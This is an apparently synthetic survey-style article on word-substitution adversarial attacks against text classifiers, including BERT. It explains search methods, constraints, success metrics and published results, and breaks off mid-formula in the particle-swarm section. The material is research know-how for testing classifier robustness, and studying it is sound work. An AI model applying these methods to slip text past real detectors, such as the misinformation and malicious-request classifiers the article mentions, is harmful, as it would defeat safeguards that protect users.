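# Word-Level Synonym Substitution Attacks on Text Classifiers

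## What a word-substitution attack is and how its success is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until the classifier assigns the text to a different category, although a human reader would still put it in the original one. Researchers have published such attacks since 2016, mostly to find out how far they can trust a classifier that scores well on ordinary test data.

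In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a film-review classifier that was right on 90% of its test data. They chose replacement words with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidate texts from the best earlier ones. One review began "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed five of the review's forty or so words: "terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, though "horrific acting" is still criticism.

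### The definition and the four parts of an attack

The classifier under attack is the victim model. Write F(x) for the label that the victim gives to a text x, and S(x) for the search space, meaning every altered version of x that the attacker can produce and that passes the tests for validity. The attack succeeds if it finds

x′ in S(x) with F(x′) ≠ F(x).

This definition is close to the one in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the widely used TextFooler attack, requires F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where ε is the minimum similarity between the two texts. The definitions agree if the similarity threshold is counted as one of the validity tests.

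Both assume that x′ has the same correct label as x, but the formula includes no test of this. If a swap turns a favourable review into a hostile one, a classifier that changes its answer is right, yet the change still counts as a success for the attacker. Yoo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Researchers disagree about how often it holds for the published attacks.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from shared components. It divides every attack into four parts. The goal is the change the attacker wants in the victim's output, usually to any wrong label but sometimes to a particular one. The transformation generates altered texts; in word substitution, it depends on a candidate source, which supplies possible replacements for a word. The constraints are the tests an altered text must pass to count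 as valid. The search method determines which altered texts to try and in what order.

The division matters because most new attacks change several parts at once. TextFooler and the genetic attack on the film review take their substitutes from the same candidate source, but they use different constraints. The genetic attack uses a language model to discard words that fit the context badly, while TextFooler requires the same part of speech and a minimum sentence similarity. They also search in quite different ways. TextFooler had the higher success rate on film reviews, 99.7% against 97.0%, but we can't tell from that comparison whether the search or the constraints made the difference. Yoo and colleagues object to this kind of comparison.

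Some constraints are much stricter than others. Attacks usually check that meaning is preserved with a sentence encoder, such as Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each text into a vector. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors serves as a proxy for similarity of meaning. To compare defences fairly, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) required a similarity of at least 0.84 and allowed no more than 50 substitutes per word. It also let the attacker change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review, or about 13 and 20 words for texts of average length. According to the paper, most existing attacks had no limit on the share of words changed, and some at times replaced every word in a sentence.

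### Tasks, datasets and victim models

Papers on these attacks repeatedly use six English datasets. The lengths below come mainly from Jin and colleagues. For the last two datasets, the lengths are those of the two sentences in a pair.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 560,000 | 152 |
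| MR | Single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | about 9,000 | 20 |
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, science and technology | 120,000 | 43 |
| SNLI | Entailment between two sentences | 550,152 | 14 and 8 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment between two sentences | 392,702 | 22 and 11 |

The AG News and Yelp sets took their present form in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). In the entailment sets, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one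 that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to ten genres of speech and writing. Its test data have a "matched" half, from genres that also occur in the training data, and a "mismatched" half, from genres that do not.

Alzantot and colleagues let the attacker alter only the hypothesis. In one example, the premise describes a runner striving for the finish line. Changing "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis changed the victim model's prediction from entailment (86% confidence) to contradiction (43% confidence, the highest of the three labels). A hypothesis has only about eight words, so an attacker has few chances to make such a change. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard here, since individual annotators' labels matched the majority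 label 89% of the time on unaltered SNLI pairs.

Most victim models are of three types. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) described a convolutional network that represents each word as a list of numbers, slides 300 filters over windows of three, four or five words, and keeps only the highest value each filter reaches in the text. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one word at a time and maintains a memory cell, using learned gates to set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much larger network of the same name that takes in the words on both sides of every position. Devlin and colleagues trained it on unlabelled text, and adapting it to a classification task takes one added output layer and some further training. Jin and colleagues measured similar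 test accuracies for the three on IMDB before any attack: 89.7% for the convolutional network, 91.2% for the LSTM and 92.2% for BERT.

### Where the substitutes come from

A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a program learns from the contexts in which a word occurs. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, but a word's nearest neighbours are a poor source of synonyms because antonyms share contexts too. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in a standard set of vectors was "good". Making that swap in a review would change its sentiment along with the classifier's answer.

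Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repaired this with a correction applied after training. Let d be the distance between two vectors, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The method moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three penalties:

- for each known pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which falls to zero once the vectors stand at right angles or further apart;
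- for each known pair of synonyms, d itself, which falls to zero when the vectors point the same way;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours before the correction, max(0, d_new − d_old), which keeps the rest of the space from drifting apart.

The known pairs, 12,802 of antonyms and 31,828 of synonyms, came from existing dictionaries and paraphrase collections. Before the correction, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive"; afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Both the genetic attack and TextFooler draw their candidate words from these counter-fitted vectors. Some neighbours are still not synonyms. "Afford" is a verb, and the corrected neighbours of "British" are "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", of which at most "UK" could replace it in a sentence. TextFooler therefore also checks each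 candidate's part of speech.

WordNet, a lexical database that Princeton University compiled by hand, groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. The attacker has to guess which sense a word has in the text. Zhang and colleagues had used a thesaurus derived from WordNet to create extra training examples by swapping synonyms into their texts, assuming, as the attacks do, that the swap doesn't change the label. HowNet, another hand-built database, breaks the meaning of each word into elementary units, and words with the same units can serve as substitutes.

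Candidates can instead come from a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. An attacker can hide a word of the text, or leave it visible, and take the model's most likely predictions for that position as candidates. These tend to fit the sentence grammatically, but the procedure does not favour synonyms. For example, both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit in "the film was ___".

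### The size of the search space

Suppose a text has W words and each word has T candidate substitutes. Each word can stay or be replaced by one of its substitutes, so there are (T + 1)^W − 1 possible altered texts, excluding the original. For a sentence of 20 words with 8 substitutes each, that is 9^20 − 1, or about 1.2 × 10^19 texts. Trying them all at a thousand texts a second would take nearly 400 million years. With 50 substitutes per word, TextFooler's maximum, the number rises to about 1.4 × 10^34.

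Constraints sharply reduce the number of possible texts. If the attacker may change at most three of the 20 words, the same 8 substitutes per word yield only 596,000 texts. A practical attack tries a tiny fraction of these. Against BERT on MR, whose sentences average 20 words, TextFooler submitted an average of 166 texts per attack. An attack's success therefore depends on which texts the search method picks.

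### Measures of success

After-attack accuracy is the victim's accuracy on the test texts once the attacker has applied every successful substitution. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack changed the victim's answer. Attackers normally skip texts that the victim already gets wrong because, as Alzantot and colleagues point out, the victim's own errors would otherwise distort the result.

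One figure converts into the other. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on a sample of 1,000 IMDB reviews, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. BERT had 909 reviews right before the attack and 136 after it, so the attack flipped 773 of the 909:

(90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9 = 85.0%.

Not every paper follows this convention. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the success rate, which would change the 13.6% to 15.0%. The two figures differ more when the victim model has low accuracy before the attack or when the attack mostly fails.

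A success rate means little unless it is reported with the perturbed-word rate and the number of queries. The perturbed-word rate is the percentage of words that the attack changed, so changing five words out of forty gives 12.5%. This rate can make attacks on long texts seem to change less than they do. When TextFooler attacked BERT, it changed 16.7% of the words on MR and only 6.1% on IMDB, but that is about 3 words in an average MR sentence and about 13 in an average IMDB film review. A query is one text submitted to the victim, with the victim's answer. Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a stand-in for running time. This number also affects the success rate directly, since an attacker who is allowed more queries will usually succeed more often.

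Papers measure how well an attack preserves meaning with sentence-encoder similarity or human ratings. The sentence-encoder score is least reliable on the entailment datasets because, as Jin and colleagues observed, it is stable only for texts of more than ten words. Some later work combines several measures into one score. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a composite of attack success, similarity of meaning and similarity of spelling. This makes attacks easier to rank, but readers can't tell from the composite alone which of the three has changed.

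### What the attacker can see

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, sort attacks by the access they require. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters the text using a substitute model, then gives the finished text to the victim model, hoping it fools both. With label-only access, the attacker can query the victim but sees only its final answer. Score-based access adds the probability the victim assigns to each class, which helps a great deal. If a swap lowers the confidence in "negative" from 78% to 70%, an attacker with scores can tell it is working, while one with only labels learns nothing until the answer flips. Maheshwary and colleagues consider label-only access the realistic case and designed their attack for it.

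Label-only access is also called "hard-label" or "decision-based", and score-based access is also called "soft-label" or "grey-box". Many papers, including those on the genetic attack and TextFooler, use just "black-box" to mean that the attacker sees scores.

White-box access gives the attacker the victim's architecture, weights and gradients. A gradient shows how fast the victim's error changes as each number in the input changes, so a single calculation can point to the words most worth replacing. Query counts are therefore comparable only between attacks with the same access. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests with TextFooler, three other black-box attacks and one white-box attack. The white-box attack had the highest success rate on both datasets, but *WADBERT* cautions that its query counts are not comparable with those of the black-box attacks.

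## Gradient-guided word swaps against recurrent and convolutional networks

White-box attacks on image classifiers directly follow the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel value slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. Samanta and Mehta (2017) point out in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* that any value from 0 to 255 makes a valid pixel, so the result is still an image.

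The classifier turns each word into a vector, and the gradient gives a direction in which to move that vector. But the vocabulary contains only a finite number of vectors, so a small step away from "good" ends at a point that matches no word. *TextBugger* (2018) describes an early workaround that takes the step and then replaces each shifted vector with the nearest real word. This method treats every word as equally worth changing and swaps them all. According to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), the result is word salad.

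### The first-order formula

The workaround is to start from words that exist and find the one that lies furthest in the right direction. Let w be the vector of the current word, v the vector of a possible replacement, J the victim's loss, and g the gradient of J with respect to w. Replacing w with v changes the loss by approximately

J(new text) − J(old text) ≈ (v − w) · g,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The attacker picks the v with the highest value. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, gave the rule in an equivalent form for single characters and then applied it to words. One pass forwards through the victim and one pass backwards yield g for every word of the text. With a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the attacker can then rank some 200,000 single swaps by arithmetic alone. Measuring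 their exact effects would take a query for each.

Suppose that word vectors had only two coordinates, that "good" sat at (1.0, 1.0) in a favourable review, and that the gradient there was (2, −1). With three candidates the sums are:

| Candidate | Vector | Displacement from "good" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| decent | (1.6, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.1) | 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1 |
| fine | (1.1, 0.8) | (0.1, −0.2) | 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
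| great | (0.7, 1.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | −2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = −1.0 |

The formula selects "decent". The nearest-word repair could easily have left "good" unchanged, because a step of 0.05 times the gradient leads to (1.1, 0.95), and the closest word to that point is still "good".

The formula is an estimate that treats the loss as linear, which is accurate very close to the embedding of "good" but may be badly wrong as far away as "decent". An attacker still has to run the altered text through the victim model to see whether the label has changed.

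### Swaps with few limits on meaning

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), predates this formula and uses a cruder test. It attacks an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM is a recurrent network, so its state at each word feeds into its state at the next. This loop prevents direct use of the chain rule, the calculus rule that gives gradients layer by layer. Papernot and colleagues therefore unfolded the network. For a 71-word review, they wrote out the same calculation 71 times, with each copy passing its state to the next. The unfolded network has no loop, so the chain rule gives a gradient for every word.

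At a given position, the attack selects the dictionary word whose displacement from the current word best matches the signs of the direction that lowers the current label's score. It makes the swap, checks the victim model's prediction, and moves to another position if the label has not changed. In the example above, the attack would choose "fine" because its displacement, like the gradient, is positive in one coordinate and negative in the other, even though the estimated rise in loss is almost three times as large for "decent".

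Before the attack, the network classified all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews correctly. The attack made it misclassify every one by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, or 12.9% of the average length of 71.06 words. But the network had learned from these reviews, and its accuracy on unseen reviews was only 78.21% even without an attack. The attack could also use any of the 10,000 words in the dictionary. It turned a complaint that began "I wouldn't rent this one" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader would still recognize this as a complaint, but would not believe a person wrote it. Papernot and colleagues left the problem of keeping sentences grammatical to future work.

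Samanta and Mehta tried to keep the text readable by restricting the replacements. They first ranked the words of a review by their contribution to its label. Measuring a contribution directly, by deleting the word and seeing how far the label's probability falls, takes one query per word, so they approximated it with the gradient. Starting from the top of the ranking, their attack deletes a word if it is an adverb with a high contribution. Otherwise it picks a candidate, again with the gradient. If the candidate is an adverb and the original word is an adjective, the attack inserts the candidate. Otherwise it replaces the word with it.

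The candidate replacements included synonyms, typing errors that happen to be real words ("god" for "good"), and keywords typical of a film's genre. The genre keywords work because "hilarious" is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film, and the classifier ignores genre. On IMDB, the attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%. Without the genre keywords, accuracy fell only to 57.31%, so more than half of the drop depended on words that need not be synonyms.

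Samanta and Mehta also report that the attack succeeded on 90.64% of the test reviews, which looks too high for that fall in accuracy. The likely reason is that the attack tries to change whatever label the network gives, even a wrong one, so some successful attacks correct the network's mistakes.

Their printed examples read better than the 2016 output, but some change the meaning. "A real winner" became "a real whiner" in a favourable review of a vampire film, and "plotless comedy" became "plotless funny" in an unfavourable review of another film.

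### What was left under strict constraints

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked Kim's convolutional network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. They allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out function words such as "the", and swaps between forms of the same word. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found 41 successful examples, or 2% of the sentences the network had classified correctly.

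The same method fooled a character-level news classifier more than 90% of the time, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. The comparison is loose, since that attack could alter up to 10% of the characters. Still, both attacks use the gradient in the same way. Readers can usually make out a word with one wrong letter, but few words have a substitute that means the same, so the constraints on word swaps left few candidates to choose from.

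In two of the 41 examples, both very negative reviews, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific" and "nice" with "wonderful", and the stronger praise was enough to change the classifier's prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such cases were too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

### Letting the gradient choose among synonyms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, used the gradient to score more candidate swaps. For each word of the text, their attack lists as synonyms all words within a fixed distance in the counter-fitted vectors. It scores each synonym by the size of the gradient times the distance that the swap covers in the gradient's direction. This is the first-order formula in geometric terms, so "decent" again scores 1.1 in the two-dimensional example, where the gradient has length 2.24 and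 the swap covers 0.49 in its direction.

The attack finds the best synonym for each word, makes the single swap with the highest score, and checks the label. If the label is unchanged, it computes a new gradient and repeats, changing at most 25% of the words. The synonym lists come from the original text and stay fixed, so a word that changes twice can't drift into another meaning.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with three query-based attacks: a greedy search, PWWS (a greedy attack that also weighs the importance of each word), and an improved genetic attack. They also ran the 2016 sign test with its choice limited to synonyms. These are the results on 200 AG News items, with success rates worked out from the reported accuracies:

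| Attack | Success, convolutional network | Seconds for 200 texts | Success, LSTM | Seconds for 200 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 sign test, synonyms only | 17.7% | 74 | 32.0% | 1,676 |
| Greedy search | 48.0% | 276 | 61.3% | 643 |
| PWWS | 57.1% | 122 | 66.9% | 28,203 |
| Improved genetic attack | 65.7% | 965 | 70.7% | 47,142 |
| Fast Gradient Projection | 57.1% | 8 | 65.7% | 29 |

Limited to synonyms, the sign test fooled this LSTM on a third of the news items, whereas it had fooled another LSTM on every review when it could use any word. The data and networks differ, but the free choice of words probably explains much of the perfect score. Fast Gradient Projection used the same synonyms and succeeded about twice as often or more, so the way an attack uses the gradient also matters.

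Its main advantage is speed. Averaged over three datasets and three networks, it was nearly 20 times faster than the greedy search and 970 times faster than the genetic attack, because one backward pass replaces a query for every synonym of every word. These ratios may partly reflect how the programs ran, since PWWS took about 230 times as long on the LSTM as on the convolutional network, while the greedy search took little more than twice as long.

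The genetic attack had the highest success rate in every test. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics, it fooled the LSTM on 92.4% of the texts, compared with 76.6% for Fast Gradient Projection. Wang and colleagues accepted the lower success rate because they wanted an attack fast enough to produce new adversarial examples throughout a classifier's training, as a defence.

### Optimising a distribution over words

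All these attacks use the gradient to pick one swap at a time. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses it to make small, continuous adjustments instead. Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the attack keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with most of the weight on the original token at the start. The victim model receives the average of all the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Because the probabilities can change by tiny amounts, the attack can adjust them with ordinary gradient descent.

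An average of many words is not a text, however. The attack therefore adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and sharpens the result, a technique called Gumbel-softmax, so that the victim sees something close to a random draw of real tokens. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had already built a Gumbel-based attack on convolutional networks and LSTMs. Guo and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms:

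attack loss + λ₁ × (improbability of the text under a language model) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original).

The attack loss falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin, and the two λs weight the penalties for clumsy wording and lost meaning. After 100 steps, the attacker draws up to 100 texts from the distribution and stops at the first one the victim model misclassifies.

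The next table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after several attacks, with the average sentence-encoder similarity in brackets. BERT-Attack and TextFooler use the victim's scores. In the transfer attack, Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 texts on BERT, using only its labels.

| Attack | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
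| Guo and colleagues, white-box | 2.5 (0.82) | 4.7 (0.92) | 3.0 (0.92) |
| Guo and colleagues, transfer | 8.8 (0.69) | 2.6 (0.83) | 8.5 (0.92) |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6 (0.63) | 5.1 (0.77) | 11.4 (0.86) |
| TextFooler | 12.6 (0.57) | 6.6 (0.74) | 13.6 (0.86) |

On AG News and IMDB, the white-box attack left BERT with less than a third of the accuracy that BERT-Attack did, and its texts were more similar to the originals. On Yelp, it lowered accuracy barely more than BERT-Attack did. The transfer attack lowered it further than both, but it needed more tries than the white-box attack and its texts were less faithful to the originals.

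The similarity scores also don't reveal changes of fact. The attack's objective penalizes clumsy wording and lost meaning but doesn't rule them out. In one news item, "The European Commission" became "The eurozone Union", which was now to open accession talks with Barcelona instead of Turkey. The output was much worse without the language-model term and included fragments such as "accessrage negotiations". In an entailment example, the premise mentions official limits for pesticide concentrations, and the hypothesis originally said that no such value existed. The attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the victim model switched from contradiction to entailment, which is at least arguably the right answer for the altered hypothesis.

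Attacks that use gradients don't have to produce awkward text, though. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) takes candidate words from a masked language model and jointly optimises which positions to change and which words to use. It penalises perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On a two-label version of SST, it succeeded against BERT 93.5% of the time with a perplexity of 266, compared with 85.7% and 314 for the method of Guo and colleagues and 82.8% and 431 for TextFooler. Measuring fluency by perplexity favours an attack that minimises perplexity, and a fluent sentence can still say the opposite of the original. This time the gradient methods were slower, with TextGrad taking 3.65 seconds per text and the method of Guo and colleagues 11.44, compared with 1.03 for TextFooler.

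More recent attacks mostly use the gradient only to decide which words to replace. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) ranked the words of tweets this way, which takes two passes per tweet, whereas ranking by queries takes one pass per word. They then tried dictionary synonyms, requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. The attack succeeded on 64.86% of the tweets that BERT had labelled negative, with about two words changed in each. But they also counted an attack as successful when BERT's confidence in "negative" fell below 50%, and one of their examples changes "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality".

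Attackers no longer need gradients to fool sentiment classifiers quickly. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, compiled a dictionary of damaging word swaps in advance and reached a 99.70% success rate with an average of 27.49 queries per text.

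## Genetic and particle-swarm attacks

An attacker with score-based access cannot use gradients to identify promising swaps and has to find them by submitting altered texts. The simplest method improves one text word by word. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues instead keeps 60 altered versions of the text at once. Fitter versions have more offspring, each child combines word choices from two parents (crossover), and random changes (mutation) introduce new word choices.

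The attack is meant to make the classifier predict a particular wrong label, called the target. The target is "positive" for a negative film review and "contradiction" for an entailment pair.

### How the genetic attack changes a word

New words enter a text through a routine called Perturb, which has four steps:

1. Pick a word of the text at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. A word's chance is proportional to the number of neighbours it has within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted vectors.
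2. List the word's 8 nearest neighbours in those vectors and drop any that lie further away than 0.5.
3. Put each remaining candidate in the word's place, rank the results with a language model, and keep the 4 candidates that fit the context best.
4. Query the victim with each of these and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

Perturb thus chooses the position randomly and the word greedily. Only the last step uses queries, at most four per call. The target's probability doesn't have to rise, so if all four candidates lower it, Perturb still returns the one that lowers it least.

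### One generation on a short sentence

Take the 15-word review "It is actually a silly film with terrible acting and a plot that goes nowhere", and suppose that the victim gives "positive" a probability of 0.08. The attack calls Perturb on the original once for each member of the first generation. With four members instead of 60, and with invented probabilities, the result might be:

| Member | Swap | Probability of "positive" | Chance of selection as a parent |
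|---|---|---|---|
| A | actually → truly | 0.25 | 25% |
| B | silly → daft | 0.30 | 30% |
| C | terrible → horrific | 0.35 | 35% |
| D | film → movie | 0.10 | 10% |

A member's fitness is the probability that the victim model assigns to the target label. No member has changed the victim model's prediction yet, so the attack creates a second generation. The fittest member, C, is copied into it unchanged, so the best probability cannot fall between generations. For each of the other three places, the attack draws two parents with probability proportional to their fitness.

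Suppose it draws B and C. At each position the child takes the word of one parent or the other with equal probability. These parents differ at two positions, so the child has one chance in four of inheriting both "daft" and "horrific". Suppose it inherits both, and its probability of "positive" is 0.46. Perturb then mutates the child by picking "actually" and replacing it with the best substitute, "truly", which raises the probability to 0.54. When the attack evaluates the new generation, it finds that this text fools the victim and stops.

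The child differs from the original in 3 of 15 words, or 20%, the most that Alzantot and colleagues allowed for film reviews. They allowed 25% for entailment hypotheses. An attack counted as a failure if it exceeded the limit or had not found an adversarial example after 20 generations.

### What the genetic attack achieved

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews from IMDB and 500 sentence pairs from SNLI, all of which the victim models had classified correctly. For the reviews the victim was an LSTM, and for the pairs it was a simpler network that adds up the word vectors of each sentence. On IMDB the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. On SNLI it succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23%. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds per review and 5 seconds per pair on one graphics card.

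The reviews were limited to 100 words, less than half the average length of an IMDB review. The 97% success rate therefore applies to short reviews, with at most 20 words changed in each. In an SNLI hypothesis, the 25% limit is about two words, so a typical successful attack changed as many words as the limit allowed.

For comparison, Alzantot and colleagues called Perturb repeatedly on a single text. This baseline succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words, so the genetic algorithm's population improved both figures. On the entailment pairs, the baseline never succeeded within the limit. But it is a weak baseline, since it picks positions at random and never tests which word matters most. TextFooler's greedy search does test this, and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found a much smaller gap between it and the genetic algorithm under the same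 constraints. The genetic algorithm had a success rate of 95.0% with about 3,226 queries per text, and the greedy search had 91.1% with about 77.

Some successful attacks replaced only one word. Changing "trite" to "petty" in "The idea is trite" flipped the classifier's label for a lukewarm review from negative (50.53% confidence) to positive (63.04%). In an entailment pair, changing "signs of protest" to "signals of protest" flipped the victim model's prediction from entailment to contradiction.

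Twenty volunteers then judged 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with the labels of unaltered reviews, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches the swaps caused. The volunteers also rated the similarity of 100 pairs of original and altered reviews from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The paper calls the perceived difference small, but 2.23 is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

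Retraining the victim model on 1,000 of the altered reviews did not protect it. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) reports that a more modern network, BERT with ordinary training, was also vulnerable, keeping only 16.4% accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack.

### Words that change more than once

Perturb looks up the neighbours of the current word in the text, which may already be a substitute, so a word can drift away from its original meaning over several generations. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that such chains of neighbours linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The algorithm allows a word to drift all the way from "terrible" to "excellent", although the language-model filter and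 the limit of 20 generations make this unlikely.

Jia and colleagues closed this gap by determining the permitted substitutes once, from the original sentence, and allowing one swap per word. This also gave the attack a well-defined search space, whereas in the 2018 version each swap changes the language model's context and so can change which other swaps are allowed.

With a population of 60 and 40 generations, the repaired attack still reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 7.9%, so drift is not necessary for a high success rate. One review began "I've finally found a movie worse than", and changing "found" to "discovered" switched the network's prediction from negative to positive. Another review took 15 changes, including "looked very cheesy" to "seemed supremely dorky". These results are not directly comparable with the 2018 results, because Jia and colleagues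 doubled the number of generations and let the attacker change any number of words.

They also point out that when any such search fails, the victim model may still misclassify a variant that the search never tried, since the median IMDB review has about 10^31 permitted variants.

### Why recombination can escape a dead end

A greedy search makes the swap that helps most at each step. It gets stuck when every further swap makes things worse, even if a different combination would have succeeded. Suppose there are three possible swaps, the victim changes its answer above 0.5, and the target's probability is as follows:

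| Swaps in the text | Probability of the target label |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 |
| C | 0.28 |
| A and B | 0.38 |
| A and C | 0.37 |
| B and C | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.45 |

The greedy search starts with A. Adding B or C then lowers the probability, so the search stops at 0.40. Even if it continued, it would reach only 0.45. The solution is B and C without A, which the search can reach only by undoing its first and best step. A population can keep B and C in separate members even though neither member scores highest, and a child of those two has a one in four chance of inheriting both.

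Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016) proved in *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* that crossover helps a search escape local optima on an artificial problem. A string of n zeros and ones scores better the more ones it has, until it lacks only k of them. Strings that lack fewer than k score badly, except for the string of all ones, which scores best. A search that only flips random positions must flip the k remaining zeros all at once, so its expected time grows as n^k. Crossover followed by mutation reduces that time by a factor of order n/log n.

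When n = 100 and k = 3, two strings that are missing different 1s differ in six positions, and crossover picks the 1 at all six with probability 1/64. Flipping each position with probability 1/100 corrects exactly the three missing 1s about once in 2.7 million tries. But if both strings are missing the same three 1s, crossover can't restore them. The population therefore has to stay diverse, and genetic algorithms often fail because the members of their populations become copies of one another.

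Dead ends may be uncommon in text classification, however. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proved that the attacker's objective is submodular for some popular neural classifiers, under a simplifying assumption. Submodular means that a swap adds less the more swaps are already in place. A greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The objective in the table above is not submodular, because B adds 0.10 to the original text but 0.32 after C. Even when the objective is submodular, 63% of the best value may not be enough to change the label.

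In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) first attacked misinformation classifiers with a modified version of BERT-Attack, a greedy method that takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Where that failed, they ran the genetic attack with a population of 40. On a fact-checking task, the success rate against BERT rose from 78% to 97%. In the same step, they also changed the word ranking and enlarged the supply of substitutes, so the gain can't be attributed to recombination alone. Yoo and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with a search that keeps the eight best texts but never combines them. With identical search spaces, the genetic algorithm did better in only one case out of 15.

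### A swarm that moves through texts

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation, a method that Eberhart and Kennedy modelled on flocks of birds in 1995. For each member of the swarm, called a particle, the method records the best position it has visited, along with the best position that any particle has found. Each particle moves partly in its old direction, partly towards its own best position and partly towards the swarm's best position. In a numerical problem, a particle's velocity is a list of numbers that the method adds to the particle's position.

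Nobody can add a number to a word, so Zang and colleagues gave the terms new meanings. A position is an altered text, and its score is the target label's probability. The velocity contains one number v for each word, which determines how likely that word is to change. Let x be the particle's current word at some place in the text, p the word at that place in the particle's own best text, and g the word there in the swarm's best text. The velocity update is

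v ← ωv + (1 − ω) × [I(p, x) + I(g, x)],

where I equals 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity survives. It falls steadily over the rounds:

ω = 0.2 + 0.6 × (T − t)/T,

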